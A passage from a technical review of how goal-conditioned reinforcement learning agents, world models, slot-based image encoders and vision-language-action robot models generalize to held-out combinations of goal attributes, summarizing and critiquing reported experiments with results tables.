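The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. The second keeps the encoder's distributions close to a standard normal distribution p(z), whose coordinates are independent. A larger β gives this second term more weight, which encourages separate coordinates for separate attributes. *Visual Reinforcement Learning with Imagined Goals* (2018) was an early paper to combine VAEs with goal-conditioned value functions. Its agent practises on goals sampled from the code space.

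A VAE's training pulls its codes towards a bell curve, which fills the gaps between training codes, but points in those gaps may not decode to anything sensible. In *Weakly Supervised Disentangled Representation for Goal-conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, Qian, You and colleagues (2022) sampled goals from such a VAE. The sampled cups were blurred and appeared only in positions that occurred in the training images.

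Their own encoder splits its 100 numbers into 49 for a cup's shape, 49 for its colour and 2 for its position. To enforce the split, they take two images that share an attribute, say the colour, exchange the two colour codes and require the decoder to rebuild both originals:

L = ‖o_A − ô_A‖₁ + ‖o_B − ô_B‖₁

If the colour code also contained information about shape, the exchange would spoil the reconstructions. Without the exchange, the robot's success at pushing a cup to its goal fell from 85% to 21%. The complete agent succeeded on 85.3% of attempts with the training cups and 84.0% with new ones, compared with 16.0% and 5.3% for the agent with the ordinary VAE.

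This shows that a position code can be independent of a cup's appearance. It's weak evidence about combining attributes, because the policy receives only two position numbers for the current image and two for the goal, with no information about shape or colour. The test also used only one object, and Qian and colleagues say that handling several objects is unsolved.

*Structured Disentangled Representations* (2018) tested, without any policy, whether a VAE can encode combinations missing from its training data. The VAE could still reconstruct combinations of digit and style that were left out of training, such as thick 7s.

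The largest study found little benefit from disentanglement itself. In *The Role of Pretrained Representations for the OOD Generalization of RL Agents*, Träuble, Dittadi and colleagues (2021) trained 240 VAEs and 11,520 policies for a simulated robot finger that had to reach or push a cube. The VAEs trained on eight cube colours and the policies on only four of them. In the reaching task, policies with more disentangled codes did slightly better on the other four colours, but this advantage disappeared after the researchers adjusted for how accurately a small network could read the cube's position and the other factors from the code. A penalty that pushed policies to rely on fewer inputs improved their generalization but did not make disentanglement useful. When the colours were also new to the VAE, the best predictor of success was how accurately such a network could still read the factors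 from images in unfamiliar colours, which suggests that the encoder was a cause of failure in those cases.

In these experiments, the code describes only the current image. The pushing policies receive the goal position directly as coordinates, and the reaching policy uses the code to locate its target, the cube. The correct action doesn't depend on colour, so the result concerns policies that need to ignore an attribute. An agent that must use both colour and position might benefit more from a code that separates them.

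*Zero-Shot Policy Transfer with Disentangled Task Representation of Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes an agent that encodes the physics of its environment separately from its goal. The agent handled new pairings of physics and goal better than earlier methods did. The method assumes that the two factors are independent, and it encodes each goal as a single unit.

### Discrete codes

If points between trained codes cause trouble, a designer can remove them. Islam, Zang and colleagues (2022), in *Discrete Factorial Representations as an Abstraction for Goal Conditioned RL*, cut the code into G segments and replace each segment cᵢ with the nearest entry in a learned list of L vectors, the codebook. The goal becomes a string of G symbols, with Lᴳ possible strings. Training adds the loss

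(β / G) Σᵢ ‖cᵢ − e(cᵢ)‖²

where e(cᵢ) is the chosen entry. This loss draws the encoder's output towards the entry, while a moving average draws the entry towards the outputs assigned to it.

The benefit for held-out combinations depends on what each segment encodes. With a single segment in the two-object illustration, the ambiguous code for "both left" would be replaced by the code for one of the two trained goals. With one segment for A's place and one for B's, "both left" would be a new combination of symbols seen in training. On coloured digits, Islam and colleagues found that one of two segments tended to encode the shape and the other the colour. The objective does not guarantee this split, and they leave enforcing compositionality to future work.

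The researchers trained agents to reach 8 or 16 positions in a maze, then tested them on four others. Agents with discrete codes did better than those with continuous ones. However, the new positions aren't held-out combinations of controlled attributes, and the agents differed in more than their codes. Both kinds earned a bonus for getting closer to the goal, but the bonus was the share of matching symbols for discrete codes and was based on cosine distance for continuous ones. The researchers credit the discrete codes' better bonus for faster learning in another maze.

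They also prove a lower bound on the expected return for unseen goals, with an extra penalty for continuous codes that does not apply to discrete ones. The bound compares an average over the training goals with an average over a distribution of goals, so it requires training goals sampled from that distribution. Deliberately withholding a combination violates this requirement. The bound also applies to the return for the snapped goal, so if a held-out goal and a trained one snap to the same string, an agent given the held-out goal counts as successful when it completes the trained one.

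### Coding the change instead of the goal

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Transduction with Latent Analogies for Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, encode the change that a task requires. Opening a drawer is then the same change whether a nearby window is open or shut. ("Offline" means that the agent learns from fixed recordings and can't try things out.)

Let d*(x, g) be the number of steps that an optimal agent needs to get from state x to goal g. Kim and colleagues describe the change from the current state s to g by comparing, from every possible state x, how far away the two are:

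α(s, g)(x) = d*(x, g) − d*(x, s)

They prove that, under their assumptions, this function does not depend on parts of the scene that the task does not involve, and that it contains enough information to act optimally. In practice, they train two encoders, ϕ and φ, so that ϕ(x)·φ(g) approximates the distance. Subtraction then gives ϕ(x)·(φ(g) − φ(s)), so the vector φ(g) − φ(s) can serve as the code. This code is a learned counterpart of describing a goal position by its displacement from the object. The proof does not apply to the learned vector, which may still depend on the window.

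The other half of the method restricts how the agent reads this code. Its value function is built around an inner product of two short vectors:

V(s, g) = Ω₁(s) · Ω₂(φ(g) − φ(s))

Kim and colleagues train V with a reward of −1 for every step before the agent reaches the goal. The policies have the same form and imitate the recorded behaviour, giving more weight to steps that raised V. One policy proposes a change for the next 10 to 30 steps, and another chooses the movements.

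The inner product helps for much the same reason that addition did in the grid of sums. If every entry in a table is a row number times a column number, then f(2,2) = f(2,1) f(1,2) / f(1,1), so three nonzero cells determine the fourth. A sum is also an inner product of two vectors of length two, since a(i) + b(j) = (a(i), 1)·(1, b(j)). Longer vectors can express more interactions, but the training data must then cover more of the table. The error bound that Kim and colleagues cite assumes adequate coverage, which a diagonal training set lacks. The bound also doesn't apply to the small network that processes the products in their implementation.

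For the held-out test, they deleted every recorded segment in which a certain task was completed in a certain context. They removed three such pairs from a scene with a drawer, a window, a cube and lock buttons, and five from a puzzle with 16 buttons. One deleted pair was opening the drawer while the window was closed and both were unlocked. An agent can get around this gap by locking the window, opening the drawer and unlocking the window again, so the researchers also counted how often it took the direct route. The table gives success rates in per cent for three related agents:

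| Code | How the agent reads it | Scene, direct | Scene, any route | Puzzle, direct | Puzzle, any route |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| φ(g) | ordinary network | 45 | 87 | 35 | 62 |
| φ(g) − φ(s) | ordinary network | 48 | 86 | 66 | 95 |
| φ(g) − φ(s) | inner product | 73 | 94 | 80 | 100 |

The overall success rate of 87% therefore included many successes that involved detours. Changing the code raised the direct success rate by 3 points in the scene and 31 in the puzzle. Changing how the agent reads the code raised it by another 25 and 14 points, respectively. These figures are averages over four training runs, whose results varied considerably. Each agent also learns its own compression of the code together with its value function, so the last two agents don't read exactly the same numbers.

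Each deleted pair combines a starting situation with a change. The recordings can still include the final arrangement, with the drawer open and the window closed and unlocked, because the detour leads to it. "Blue cube on green plate" is a harder goal after diagonal training, because no demonstration ends that way.

### Joining segments and recombining attributes

The training data may contain one recording that leads from state 2 to state 3 and another that leads from state 3 to state 4, but none that leads from 2 to 4. An agent that can still get from 2 to 4 has joined, or "stitched", the two segments over time. Ghugare, Geist and colleagues (2024), in *Closing the Gap between TD Learning and Supervised Learning*, call this combinatorial generalization because the state and the goal each occur in training but never in the same trajectory.

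Ghugare and colleagues show that agents trained to imitate the actions that led to a goal are not guaranteed to stitch together parts of different recordings. Even unlimited data doesn't fix this, because more recordings from the same sources never contain the missing pair of start and goal. Methods that pass value estimates backwards from state to state can stitch, because the value of reaching state 4 spreads to state 3 and then to state 2. The researchers gave imitation learners a similar ability by changing the training data. They take a recorded goal, find a nearby state in another trajectory, and use a later state from that trajectory as the new goal. This improved results by a factor of up to 2.5 across ten environments. They had to build new datasets for the test because a standard collection already contained the supposedly unseen pairs.

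In all of these cases, the complete goal appears in the recordings. State 4 is recorded, and the agent lacks only a route to it from state 2. If no recording contains a blue cube on a green plate, no chain of recorded segments can end there. Success at stitching is therefore not evidence that an agent can recombine goal attributes.

Stitching and generalization to unseen combinations of goal attributes are easy to confuse because both are called compositional generalization. Kim and colleagues cite Ghugare and colleagues and the theorem of Wiedemer and colleagues as work on compositional generalization, but later distinguish stitching from their own problem. Their results suggest that an agent can be good at stitching and still generalize poorly to unseen combinations. HIQL, a hierarchical agent without the learned goal codes, averaged 67.0% on six maze tasks, where stitching is the main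 difficulty, and 11.0% on eight manipulation tasks. Kim and colleagues' agent averaged 65.0% on the maze tasks and 56.3% on the manipulation tasks. The manipulation tasks differ from mazes in many other ways, so this evidence is only suggestive.

### AnyGoal

An agent can also reach goals by planning with a world model, a network that predicts what each action will do. In *AnyGoal*, Nam, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) test whether such models still work when a new goal requires unfamiliar combinations of familiar states and actions. They train each model on recordings of experts doing one task and then change the task. For example, the experts in Push-T push a T-shaped block into place, but in the variant Avoid-T, the agent must move to a corner without touching the block.

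For each of eight variants of four tasks, the researchers check that each factor, such as the agent's position, the block's position or the action, stays within its training range and mostly in regions common in training. They then measure how rare the full combinations of factors are. These combinations are under-represented in training but not necessarily absent, so the condition is looser than holding them out entirely.

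Five of the models work from images: LeWorldModel, Sensorimotor World Model, DINO-WM, DriftWorld and IRASim. Three smaller models receive the true positions and angles instead. A planner tries out 300 action sequences at a time in the model and keeps refining those whose predicted outcome is closest to the goal. Averaging the reported success rates (in per cent) within each group gives:

| Trained task and new task | Images, trained | Images, new | True states, trained | True states, new |
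|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross two rooms; follow a route | 91 | 83 | 100 | 100 |
| Push block into place; avoid block | 58 | 25 | 91 | 100 |
| Push block into place; lay it across the target | 58 | 28 | 91 | 64 |
| Push block into place; push it away | 58 | 34 | 91 | 79 |
| Insert peg; move around the box | 40 | 49 | 72 | 87 |
| Insert peg; extract it | 40 | 14 | 72 | 20 |
| Move cube; move only the gripper | 41 | 45 | 25 | 77 |
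| Move cube; grasp it diagonally | 41 | 35 | 25 | 16 |

With true states, success stayed about the same or rose in every variant without object contact and fell in every variant with contact. The models' predictions often worsened much more than their plans did. With the block laid across the target, one true-state model's one-step error was 476 times its very small error on the original task.

Expert recordings make it easy for a model to ignore its action input. If the expert always takes action π(s) in state s, the model can predict the result of π(s) whatever action it receives and still make no training errors. As with a scene shortcut, the state alone determines the prediction. Nam and colleagues fed models different actions in the same state and found that the predictions changed less where the experts' behaviour was one-sided.

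Their theoretical argument is that training need not cover every combination of state and action. Suppose a gripper can be in 10 places, a block in 10 places, and there are 5 commands, which makes 500 combinations. When nothing touches, the gripper's next position depends only on its current position and the command, and the block stays where it is. Fifty well-chosen combinations can then cover everything that matters for predicting either one. During contact, the block's next position may depend on all three, and the saving disappears. In general, each factor k follows

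z_k,next = T_k,r(u_k)

where u_k contains only the parts of the state and action that affect it, and r is the current regime, such as free motion, contact or grasping. If a test stays within the training range of every u_k, a model that has learned each T_k,r correctly will predict correctly, even when the full combination is new. *Learning by Analogy* makes the same kind of argument with its "parents".

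The argument depends heavily on the word "correctly", since a model that ignores actions also fits the recordings. Nam and colleagues state that expert recordings alone may not identify the right mechanisms, and they present the argument as a sufficient condition. The argument also wouldn't justify a lack of coverage in the diagonal-grasp task, which they describe as a new kind of contact.

### Whether the code or its reader is at fault

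The clearest sign of a faulty code comes from two AnyGoal models with the same kind of encoder and predictor. LeWorldModel pushes its codes towards a bell-curve distribution, while Sensorimotor World Model requires that another network can recover the action from two successive codes. Both succeeded on 84.7% of attempts at Push-T, but on Avoid-T LeWorldModel scored 27.3% and Sensorimotor World Model 85.3%. A true-state model with the same type of predictor scored 100%, so the dynamics were learnable from the recordings. However, the two image models also differ in how many past frames they use, and LeWorldModel did better on the task of laying the block across the target (46% against 32%). Each encoder also processes both the current image and the goal, so we can't tell from the scores which one it encoded badly.

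The two-room task looks like a cleaner test because its new goals involve no unfamiliar images. Three of the five image models planned worse there, although two of them predicted better than before and the third about as well. Nam and colleagues attribute the worse planning to the geometry of the learned codes, but a learned goal code can't explain it for DriftWorld and IRASim, which measure the distance to the goal in pixels.

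Kim and colleagues' experiments with camera images also suggest that the separate goal code is a problem, though they used ordinary tasks with nothing held out. Every agent that encoded the goal separately scored 0 on both button puzzles, whether it processed the code with an ordinary network or an inner product. HIQL, which lacks this separate code, scored 73% and 60%. The researchers suspect that comparing the current and goal images early in the network preserves details that a separate goal code loses.

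The strongest evidence that the network using the code matters comes from Kim and colleagues, who kept the type of code, changed that network, and saw direct success rise by 25 and 14 points. Their experiment withheld pairs of context and task. None of these studies traces an error on a withheld pairing of goal attributes to the goal code itself. To test for this, an experimenter could train a simple readout on the codes of trained goals and check whether it recovers both attributes of a withheld goal. If it does and the agent still completes the wrong goal, the policy or value function is misusing information that the code contains.

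## Comparisons of object-centric and ordinary image encoders

Agents with object-centric encoders usually differ from the agents they are compared with in other ways, such as the policy network, the planner or the amount of pretraining. Testing whether the encoder itself helps requires changing only the encoder while keeping the learner and the task fixed. Several groups have done roughly this since 2023, mostly with slot-based encoders.

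### How slots divide an image

An ordinary encoder cuts an image into a grid of patches and outputs either one vector per patch (a "dense" representation) or one vector for the whole image (a "global" one). DINOv2, a widely used encoder pretrained on unlabelled images, turns a 224 × 224-pixel image into 256 patch vectors. A slot-based encoder adds a module called Slot Attention, which condenses the patch vectors into a few vectors, often seven, called slots.

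The module compares every patch vector xᵢ with every slot sⱼ and computes the weight

Wᵢⱼ = exp(k(xᵢ)·q(sⱼ) / √D) / Σₗ exp(k(xᵢ)·q(sₗ) / √D)

where k and q are learned projections and D is the length of the projected vectors. The sum in the denominator runs over the slots, so each patch has a total weight of 1 to share out among them. If a patch's scores for three slots are 3, 1 and 0, its weights are about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. One slot can gain weight on a patch only if the others lose it, which is why researchers say that slots compete for regions of the image.

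Each slot then takes a weighted average of the patches, and a small recurrent network uses that average to update the slot. After a few rounds, a decoder reconstructs the image, or the patch vectors, from the slots alone. Training uses no object labels, but patches of one object tend to resemble each other, so a single vector can summarise them more easily than it can summarise pieces of several objects. In a robot scene shown in *More Structure, Not More Capacity* (Li, Chapin and colleagues, 2026), one slot covered 122 of the 196 patches, mostly tabletop, while smaller slots covered the cube and the goal marker.

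### Held-out combinations in a question-answering test

The most careful comparison on held-out combinations is in *Are Object-Centric Representations Better At Compositional Generalization?*, which tests models on questions about computer-generated pictures. In CLEVRTex, one of its three visual worlds, objects come in 8 shapes, 3 sizes and 8 materials, which makes 192 kinds. The researchers reserved 20% of these kinds for the test and trained models on 80%, 40% or 20% of all kinds. They split the second world, MOVi-C, the same way. In the third, Super-CLEVR, models trained on such large shares did as well on new combinations as on trained ones, so the researchers cut the shares to 10%, 5% and 1%, the smallest being about 27 of 2,688 kinds of vehicle.

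The study compared two image encoders, DINOv2 and SigLIP2, with a slot version of each. SigLIP2 was pretrained on images with captions. Each slot version learned to reconstruct the original encoder's patch vectors from seven slots. A transformer with either two or five layers, here called the reader, then received the image vectors and the question and chose an answer.

Because 256 vectors cost the reader about four times as much computation per training step as seven slots do, the researchers also adjusted the number of training steps. In another control, they reduced DINOv2's output to seven vectors with a trained attention layer that has no competition between slots. The table gives accuracy in per cent on held-out objects in CLEVRTex, by the share of all kinds of object in the training set:

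| Input to the reader | Small reader, 80% | 40% | 20% | Large reader, 80% | 40% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 42.1 | 41.5 | 41.6 | 42.0 | 41.8 | 41.4 |
| DINOv2, 256 vectors | 69.5 | 58.8 | 50.0 | 85.4 | 70.3 | 55.4 |
| DINOv2 reduced to 7 vectors | 68.4 | 54.1 | 47.7 | 78.9 | 67.9 | 53.8 |
| 7 slots built on DINOv2 | 76.5 | 71.2 | 55.6 | 82.5 | 73.3 | 55.5 |
| True properties of each object | 94.6 | 89.0 | 70.2 | 99.2 | 97.5 | 76.2 |

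With the small reader, slots led DINOv2 by 6 to 12 percentage points. With the large reader, slots trailed by 3 points at the widest coverage, led by 3 in the middle and tied at the narrowest. In the other two worlds, the large reader did better with DINOv2 at the two wider coverages, and the encoders were within half a point of each other at the narrowest. Only the small-reader results clearly support the claim in the paper's abstract that object-centric encoders are "superior in harder compositional generalization settings".

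Slots beat the seven-vector version of DINOv2 in all six columns, so their advantage doesn't come merely from being compact. Some of it may come from the slot encoders having trained on pictures from the same world, which DINOv2 itself had not. Using only seven slots also lowered their scores. With eleven, the large reader scored 85.7%, 74.3% and 56.8%, slightly or clearly ahead of DINOv2 at every coverage.

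Slots helped most when data or computation was limited. On MOVi-C at the widest coverage, the large reader did better with DINOv2 than with slots only when it had all 40,000 training images. On Super-CLEVR at the widest coverage, the reader with DINOv2 needed 1.5 times the computation to match the best result with slots, and scored 3.5 points higher with three times the computation.

Training coverage affected accuracy much more than the choice of encoder did. Cutting the share of combinations seen in training from 80% to 20% lowered the large reader's accuracy by 30 points with DINOv2 and 27 with slots, while switching encoders changed it by at most 3 points. More images generally did not make up for fewer combinations, as nearly all models did at least as well with about 16,000 images from the training set with the most combinations as with 40,000 from the middle one.

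The last row of the table is the most informative about factored representations in general, because this reader received the true properties of every visible object and so was not affected by encoder errors. When trained at the narrowest coverage, the large version of this reader answered 99.6% of questions correctly on trained combinations and 76.2% on held-out ones.

### Slots connected to large language models

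In *Lost in the Slots*, Dev, Sahdev and colleagues (2026) used much larger downstream models. They connected slot encoders and ordinary ones to pretrained language models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, tuned the combined models on visual instructions, and tested them on standard benchmarks. With the 7-billion-parameter Vicuna, DINOv2's patch vectors gave 86.8% on questions about whether an object is in the picture, compared with 82.6% for the best slot encoder. On locating an object from its description, the scores were 67.4% and 45.1%.

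These benchmarks show how much information slots can lose, but not which encoder is better for recombining attributes, because they withhold no combinations. Dev and colleagues kept the regions found by one slot encoder, FT-DINO, but replaced each slot with a plain average of the DINOv2 vectors in its region. A simple classifier then named the object's category correctly 61.2% of the time, compared with 49.1% using the original slots. The regions were the same, so the loss came from how the encoder computes the slot vector. Using 144 slots instead of 7 raised both scores but left a gap of 9 points. If a cube's colour is lost in the same way, a policy that receives only the slots can't follow an instruction that depends on that colour.

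The two question-answering studies agree more than their conclusions suggest, since in both, slots did relatively worse as the network reading them grew. In the first, slots lost most of their advantage when the reader went from two layers to five. In the second, Dev and colleagues found that larger language models gained more from patch vectors than from slots. With their smallest language model, two slot encoders beat DINOv2 on CV-Bench, a test that includes spatial relations (46.7% and 45.0%, against 44.3%). With the 7-billion-parameter model of the same family, DINOv2 led, 63.8% to 60.8%. Slots seem to do some grouping that a small network would struggle to learn, while a larger network can make better use of the detail that slots discard.

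### Good reconstructions and a poor policy

An encoder that separates objects well may still be a poor basis for control. In *When Object-Centric World Models Meet Policy Learning*, Ferraro, Nakano and colleagues (2025) compared DLPWM, a world model they built on particles like those of the goal-reaching agents described earlier, with DreamerV3, an established agent whose world model doesn't divide the scene into objects. DLPWM's policy learns partly from experience that the model simulates.

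To test generalization, they created a simulated table with a cube, a ring or an L-shaped block in red, blue or green. They trained the world models on seven of the nine combinations and held out two. Any seven combinations link all the shapes and colors, so if the effects of shape and color simply added together, those seven would determine the other two. On a measure of image similarity where 1 is perfect, DLPWM's reconstructions scored 0.943 on both trained and held-out combinations, while DreamerV3's scored 0.933 on trained combinations and 0.936 on held-out ones. When they predicted 15 steps ahead on held-out objects, the two models did equally well on a second measure, which estimates how different two images look to people.

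The researchers trained the policies only to lift a cube, so they didn't test control on the held-out pairs. That would also have been an easy test of goal-following, because the arena contains only one object to lift and the robot doesn't need colour or shape to choose it.

On cube lifting, DLPWM's policies learned to reach the cube within 100,000 steps but struggled to grasp and lift it, and DreamerV3 did better. Ferraro and colleagues examined the cube's particle around 39 moments of contact. The particle's position, scale and appearance values began to change up to ten frames before the gripper touched the cube, though the cube itself hadn't changed. They suspect that the approaching arm disturbs the particle, giving the policy unreliable information during the grasp. Occasionally a vector also switched to a different object.

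This explanation fits the good reconstruction scores, because an error of a few pixels in the cube's position barely changes a score averaged over the whole picture but can make a grasp fail. However, the researchers did not test the explanation by removing the disturbance, and they trained each policy only twice. DLPWM and DreamerV3 also use different networks to predict the future, so the encoder may not account for the whole difference.

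### Robots with exchangeable encoders

Imitation learning allows a cleaner comparison, because the experimenter can freeze each encoder and train the same policy network on the same demonstrations. Chapin, Dellandrea and Chen (2025), in *Is an object-centric representation beneficial for robotic manipulation?*, compared slots from SAVi with global vectors from DINO (the predecessor of DINOv2) and R3M (an encoder pretrained on videos of people). The simulated robot had to push a red cube to a target, lift it to a set position or put it into a green bin.

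With R3M, the robot succeeded at pushing 88% of the time, but only 26% when the other objects had unfamiliar colours. With SAVi, its success rate fell from 69% to 55%. On lifting, it succeeded 56% of the time with SAVi and never with R3M or DINO. It never succeeded at the bin task with any encoder. SAVi had an advantage because it was trained on images from these tasks. The zeros for DINO should also be treated with caution, because Li and colleagues later reached 32.6% on a similar lifting task using a DINO global vector, though with a second camera, the arm's joint positions and the goal's location in the camera images as additional inputs.

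Li and colleagues kept these inputs fixed and changed only the encoder. Success rose from 32.6% with the global vector to 55.0% with 14 slots, seven for each camera. A coarse grid of 32 patch vectors did no better than the global vector, so having more vectors was not enough to improve success. The full grid of 392 vectors scored 1.0%, but it used so much memory that the policy was limited to one input frame and one planned step, so we cannot judge the encoding from this result. The test placed a red cube and its goal in new positions, so it did not measure generalization to new combinations of colours or objects.

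Chapin, Machado and colleagues (2026), in *Spotlighting Task-Relevant Features*, ran a larger study in simulation and on a real arm. Its closest match is between DINOv2's patch vectors and DINOSAUR*, which adds slots to the same frozen encoder, along with a layer that carries them from frame to frame. The table gives success rates in per cent:

| Change at test time | Patch vectors | Slots |
|---|---|---|
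| Simulation, new objects in view | 39 | 21 |
| Simulation, new textures | 27 | 48 |
| Simulation, new lighting | 52 | 71 |
| Real robot, new objects in view | 6 | 27 |
| Real robot, new textures | 8 | 29 |

Slots helped in four cases and hurt in one. On LIBERO, the study's only benchmark with many multi-object tasks, the researchers reported success only on the training conditions.

Results are similar for planning with a world model. In *Better Slots, Better Worlds*, Nazirjonov, Prasanna and colleagues (2026) trained a model that predicts slots and used it to plan towards a goal image, mainly in the block-pushing task Push-T. They compared it with DINO-WM and LeWorldModel, which also appear in the AnyGoal experiments. When an object's colour changed, planning over slots was the most robust, while DINO-WM's performance fell moderately and LeWorldModel's collapsed. All three failed when an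 object had a new shape, which changes how it moves on contact.

Here is what was new in each of these tests:

| Comparison | Task | New at test time |
|---|---|---|
| *Are Object-Centric Representations Better At Compositional Generalization?* | answering questions | combinations of object properties |
| Dev and colleagues | answering questions | no deliberately withheld combinations |
| Ferraro and colleagues | reconstructing and predicting images | two pairs of shape and colour |
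| Ferraro and colleagues | lifting a cube | no new objects |
| Chapin and colleagues, 2025 | moving a red cube | colours and sizes of other objects, background |
| Chapin and colleagues, 2026 | several manipulation tasks | extra objects, textures, lighting |
| Li and colleagues | lifting a red cube | positions of cube and goal |
| Nazirjonov and colleagues | planning to a goal image | one unfamiliar colour, size, shape or scene setting at a time |

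The two tests with held-out combinations involve no actions, and the robot tests hold out no combination of goal attributes. A robot can handle a new tablecloth by learning to ignore it. In diagonal training, however, two attributes always go together, and a robot trained this way would have to use both to put a blue cube on a green plate.

### Different opponents and different tasks

Slots look better against weak baselines. *SegDAC* (2025) reports that a reinforcement-learning agent with one vector per segmented object outperformed an agent with a global vector on seven of eight manipulation tasks and tied on the eighth. But the global vector was an average over all image patches, which discards much of the information about where things are.

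Patch vectors from a strong pretrained encoder are a harder baseline to beat because they already contain information about objects. Dev and colleagues trained a small classifier to judge from two DINOv2 patch vectors whether the patches belong to the same object. For small objects, the classifier was right 79.2% of the time, compared with 69.8% for FT-DINO's slot assignments. For large objects, the slots were more accurate, at 75.4% compared with 71.1%. Unlike the slots, the classifier was trained on labelled objects, so its accuracy shows what the patch vectors contain rather than what a policy would extract from a few demonstrations. In the study by Nazirjonov and colleagues, the small difference between slots and DINO-WM also suggests that much of the robustness comes from pretraining, though that comparison is inexact too because the slots used the newer DINOv3.

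Whether a comparison finds a benefit from separating objects also depends on the task. In *An Investigation into Pre-Training Object-Centric Representations for Reinforcement Learning* (2023), an agent given the true state of every object scored 0.974 on a task of reaching a goal object, and an agent with an ordinary convolutional network scored 0.987. On a task that required comparing objects, the first agent scored 0.973 and the second scored 0.225.

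### Merged, split and swapped slots

The number of slots explains the one case in the 2026 robot study where slots hurt. When a scene contains more objects than slots, some slots have to cover several objects. Chapin and colleagues saw features of the added objects leak into the slots for the gripper and the target. They varied the number of slots in a version pretrained on robot videos and trained a new policy for each number. With 4 slots, the robot succeeded only 34% of the time when there were extra objects. With 10, it succeeded 76% of the time in familiar scenes and 46% with extra objects. With 20, both rates were about 60%. Extra slots isolate the new objects, but in a simple scene they can also split the target into parts, which the policy then has to recombine.

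Slots that follow objects more cleanly help planning. Nazirjonov and colleagues saved their slot encoder at different stages of its training and measured how well its slots matched the true objects. On Push-T, the quality of the match correlated very strongly with planning success (r = 0.96), although gains levelled off once the slots were good. Later versions of the encoder had also trained for longer, so other improvements could have contributed. Planning with the bad slots of another encoder, VideoSAUR, still succeeded 74.7% of the time. This rose to 85.3% when the model also received the agent's own position and had to predict hidden slots during training. The better slots reached 84.7% without either addition.

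A planner that compares slots with those of a goal image also has to match the slots that represent the same object. If the cube is in slot 1 now and in slot 2 in the goal image, comparing the slots in order gives a large distance even when the scenes are identical. The planner in *Slot-MPC* (Spieler, Villar-Corrales and Behnke, 2026) therefore pairs the predicted slots with the goal slots to minimize the total distance.

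This pairing could itself cause an error with goal attributes. Suppose each slot contains just a position and a colour, with red as 0 and blue as 1. The red cube is at position 0 and the blue cube at 10, and the goal image shows them exchanged:

current slots: (0, 0) and (10, 1);  goal slots: (10, 0) and (0, 1)

The squared distance is 100 + 100 = 200 when each cube is paired with its own goal, and 1 + 1 = 2 when each is paired with the goal of the other colour. The smallest-distance rule selects the second pairing, which leaves the planner almost nothing to correct, so it doesn't move either cube. Real slots contain many more numbers, and whether this mismatch occurs depends on how strongly they encode colour compared with position. Spieler and colleagues report better planning than with representations that aren't object-centric, but only a test that swaps the goals of similar objects would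 reveal this kind of mismatch.

Occlusion causes a simpler failure. Li and colleagues trained their slot policy to stack a red cube on a green one, and it succeeded 5.3% of the time. In 72% of attempts the robot never grasped the red cube. The arm hid it from one camera on approach, and the encoder had no memory of slots from earlier frames.

### Readers that relearn the combinations

A reader given the true properties of every object still dropped to 76.2%, which none of these defects explains. The narrowest CLEVRTex training set contained about 38 kinds of object, more than twice the 17 that would determine an additive rule if well chosen. Answering questions is not simply additive, but a shortage of information probably isn't the whole reason for the drop. The reader may have learned features for whole objects, such as "small rusty cube", that don't apply to new combinations. Lippl and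 Stachenfeld's memorization leak is an error of this kind, and it can occur even when the input is perfectly disentangled.

World models show the same limit. Even when Nam and colleagues gave predictors the true positions and angles, the predictors planned worse on new tasks with contact, so a better image encoder alone would not have closed the gap. A more powerful reader did not help with the questions either. At the widest coverage in CLEVRTex, increasing the reader's depth from five to fifteen layers lowered accuracy on held-out objects from 85.4% to 83.8% with DINOv2 and from 82.5% to 81.6% with slots.

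## Behavioural tests of fine-tuned robot models on held-out combinations

Released vision-language-action models sometimes complete combinations missing from their demonstrations and often fall back on familiar tasks, and the balance differs widely between models.

Developers usually pretrain a robot model on images, text and recordings from many robots, then fine-tune it to imitate demonstrations of particular tasks. The fine-tuning objective measures only how well the model predicts the demonstrated movements. If the images alone are enough to predict those movements, using the instruction does not improve the model's score.

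### Five untrained pairs in LIBERO-Goal

The LIBERO-Goal scene contains a wine bottle, a bowl, a packet of cream cheese, a plate, a stove, a rack and a cabinet. Its ten tasks share this scene and the same range of starting positions, with 50 demonstrations each. Six of the tasks put an object somewhere, and they cover the grid of objects and destinations as follows (x for a demonstrated pair, o for a held-out pair in the test, and a dot for a pair outside both):

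```
               cabinet   rack   plate   stove   bowl
wine bottle       x       x       o       o      .
bowl              x       .       x       x      .
cream cheese      o       .       o       o      x
```

One of the four dots would require putting the bowl inside itself. Yang and colleagues gave the five held-out instructions to four released models without further training. Three come from the company Physical Intelligence (π0, π0.5 and π0-FAST) and one from NVIDIA (GR00T N1.7). The instructions reused phrases from the demonstrated tasks, so the wording itself contained nothing new. Each model had 150 attempts at each pair, and the table gives success in per cent:

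| Instruction | π0 | π0.5 | π0-FAST | GR00T N1.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six demonstrated pairs, average | 94.6 | 97.4 | 88.8 | 96.1 |
| Wine bottle on plate | 6.0 | 52.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Wine bottle on stove | 2.0 | 77.3 | 0.7 | 0.0 |
| Cream cheese on cabinet | 0.0 | 78.7 | 7.3 | 6.7 |
| Cream cheese on plate | 4.0 | 24.7 | 88.0 | 0.7 |
| Cream cheese on stove | 2.7 | 22.0 | 1.3 | 2.7 |
| Five held-out pairs, average | 2.9 | 50.9 | 19.5 | 2.0 |

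For each of the five pairs, at least one model succeeded in 22% or more of its attempts, so all five are physically possible. Nearly all of π0-FAST's successes came from a single pair, which its average does not show.

The graph of demonstrated pairs has two pieces. One links the wine bottle and the bowl (as an object) with the cabinet, rack, plate and stove. The other contains only the cream cheese and the bowl (as a destination). Under an additive rule, the demonstrations therefore determine the two held-out wine-bottle pairs but none of the three held-out cream-cheese pairs. Every demonstration that picks up the cream cheese takes it to the bowl, so once the gripper holds the cream cheese, training never rewards the model for reading the destination. The model does have to read the destination when the gripper holds the wine bottle, because some demonstrations go to the cabinet and others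 to the rack.

Success rates don't follow this division neatly. π0.5 averaged 65% on the wine-bottle pairs and 42% on the cream-cheese pairs, as expected, but its best result was on one of the cream-cheese pairs. π0-FAST showed the opposite pattern, averaging less than 1% on the wine-bottle pairs and 32% on the cream-cheese pairs. The other two models almost always failed. Five pairs are too few to show whether connectivity matters here. The graph also leaves out relevant training. Other tasks in the same scene involve the plate and the stove, and Chen and colleagues note that the official π0.5 model was fine-tuned on all four LIBERO suites. Pretraining may have included more relevant examples.

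### What the robots did instead

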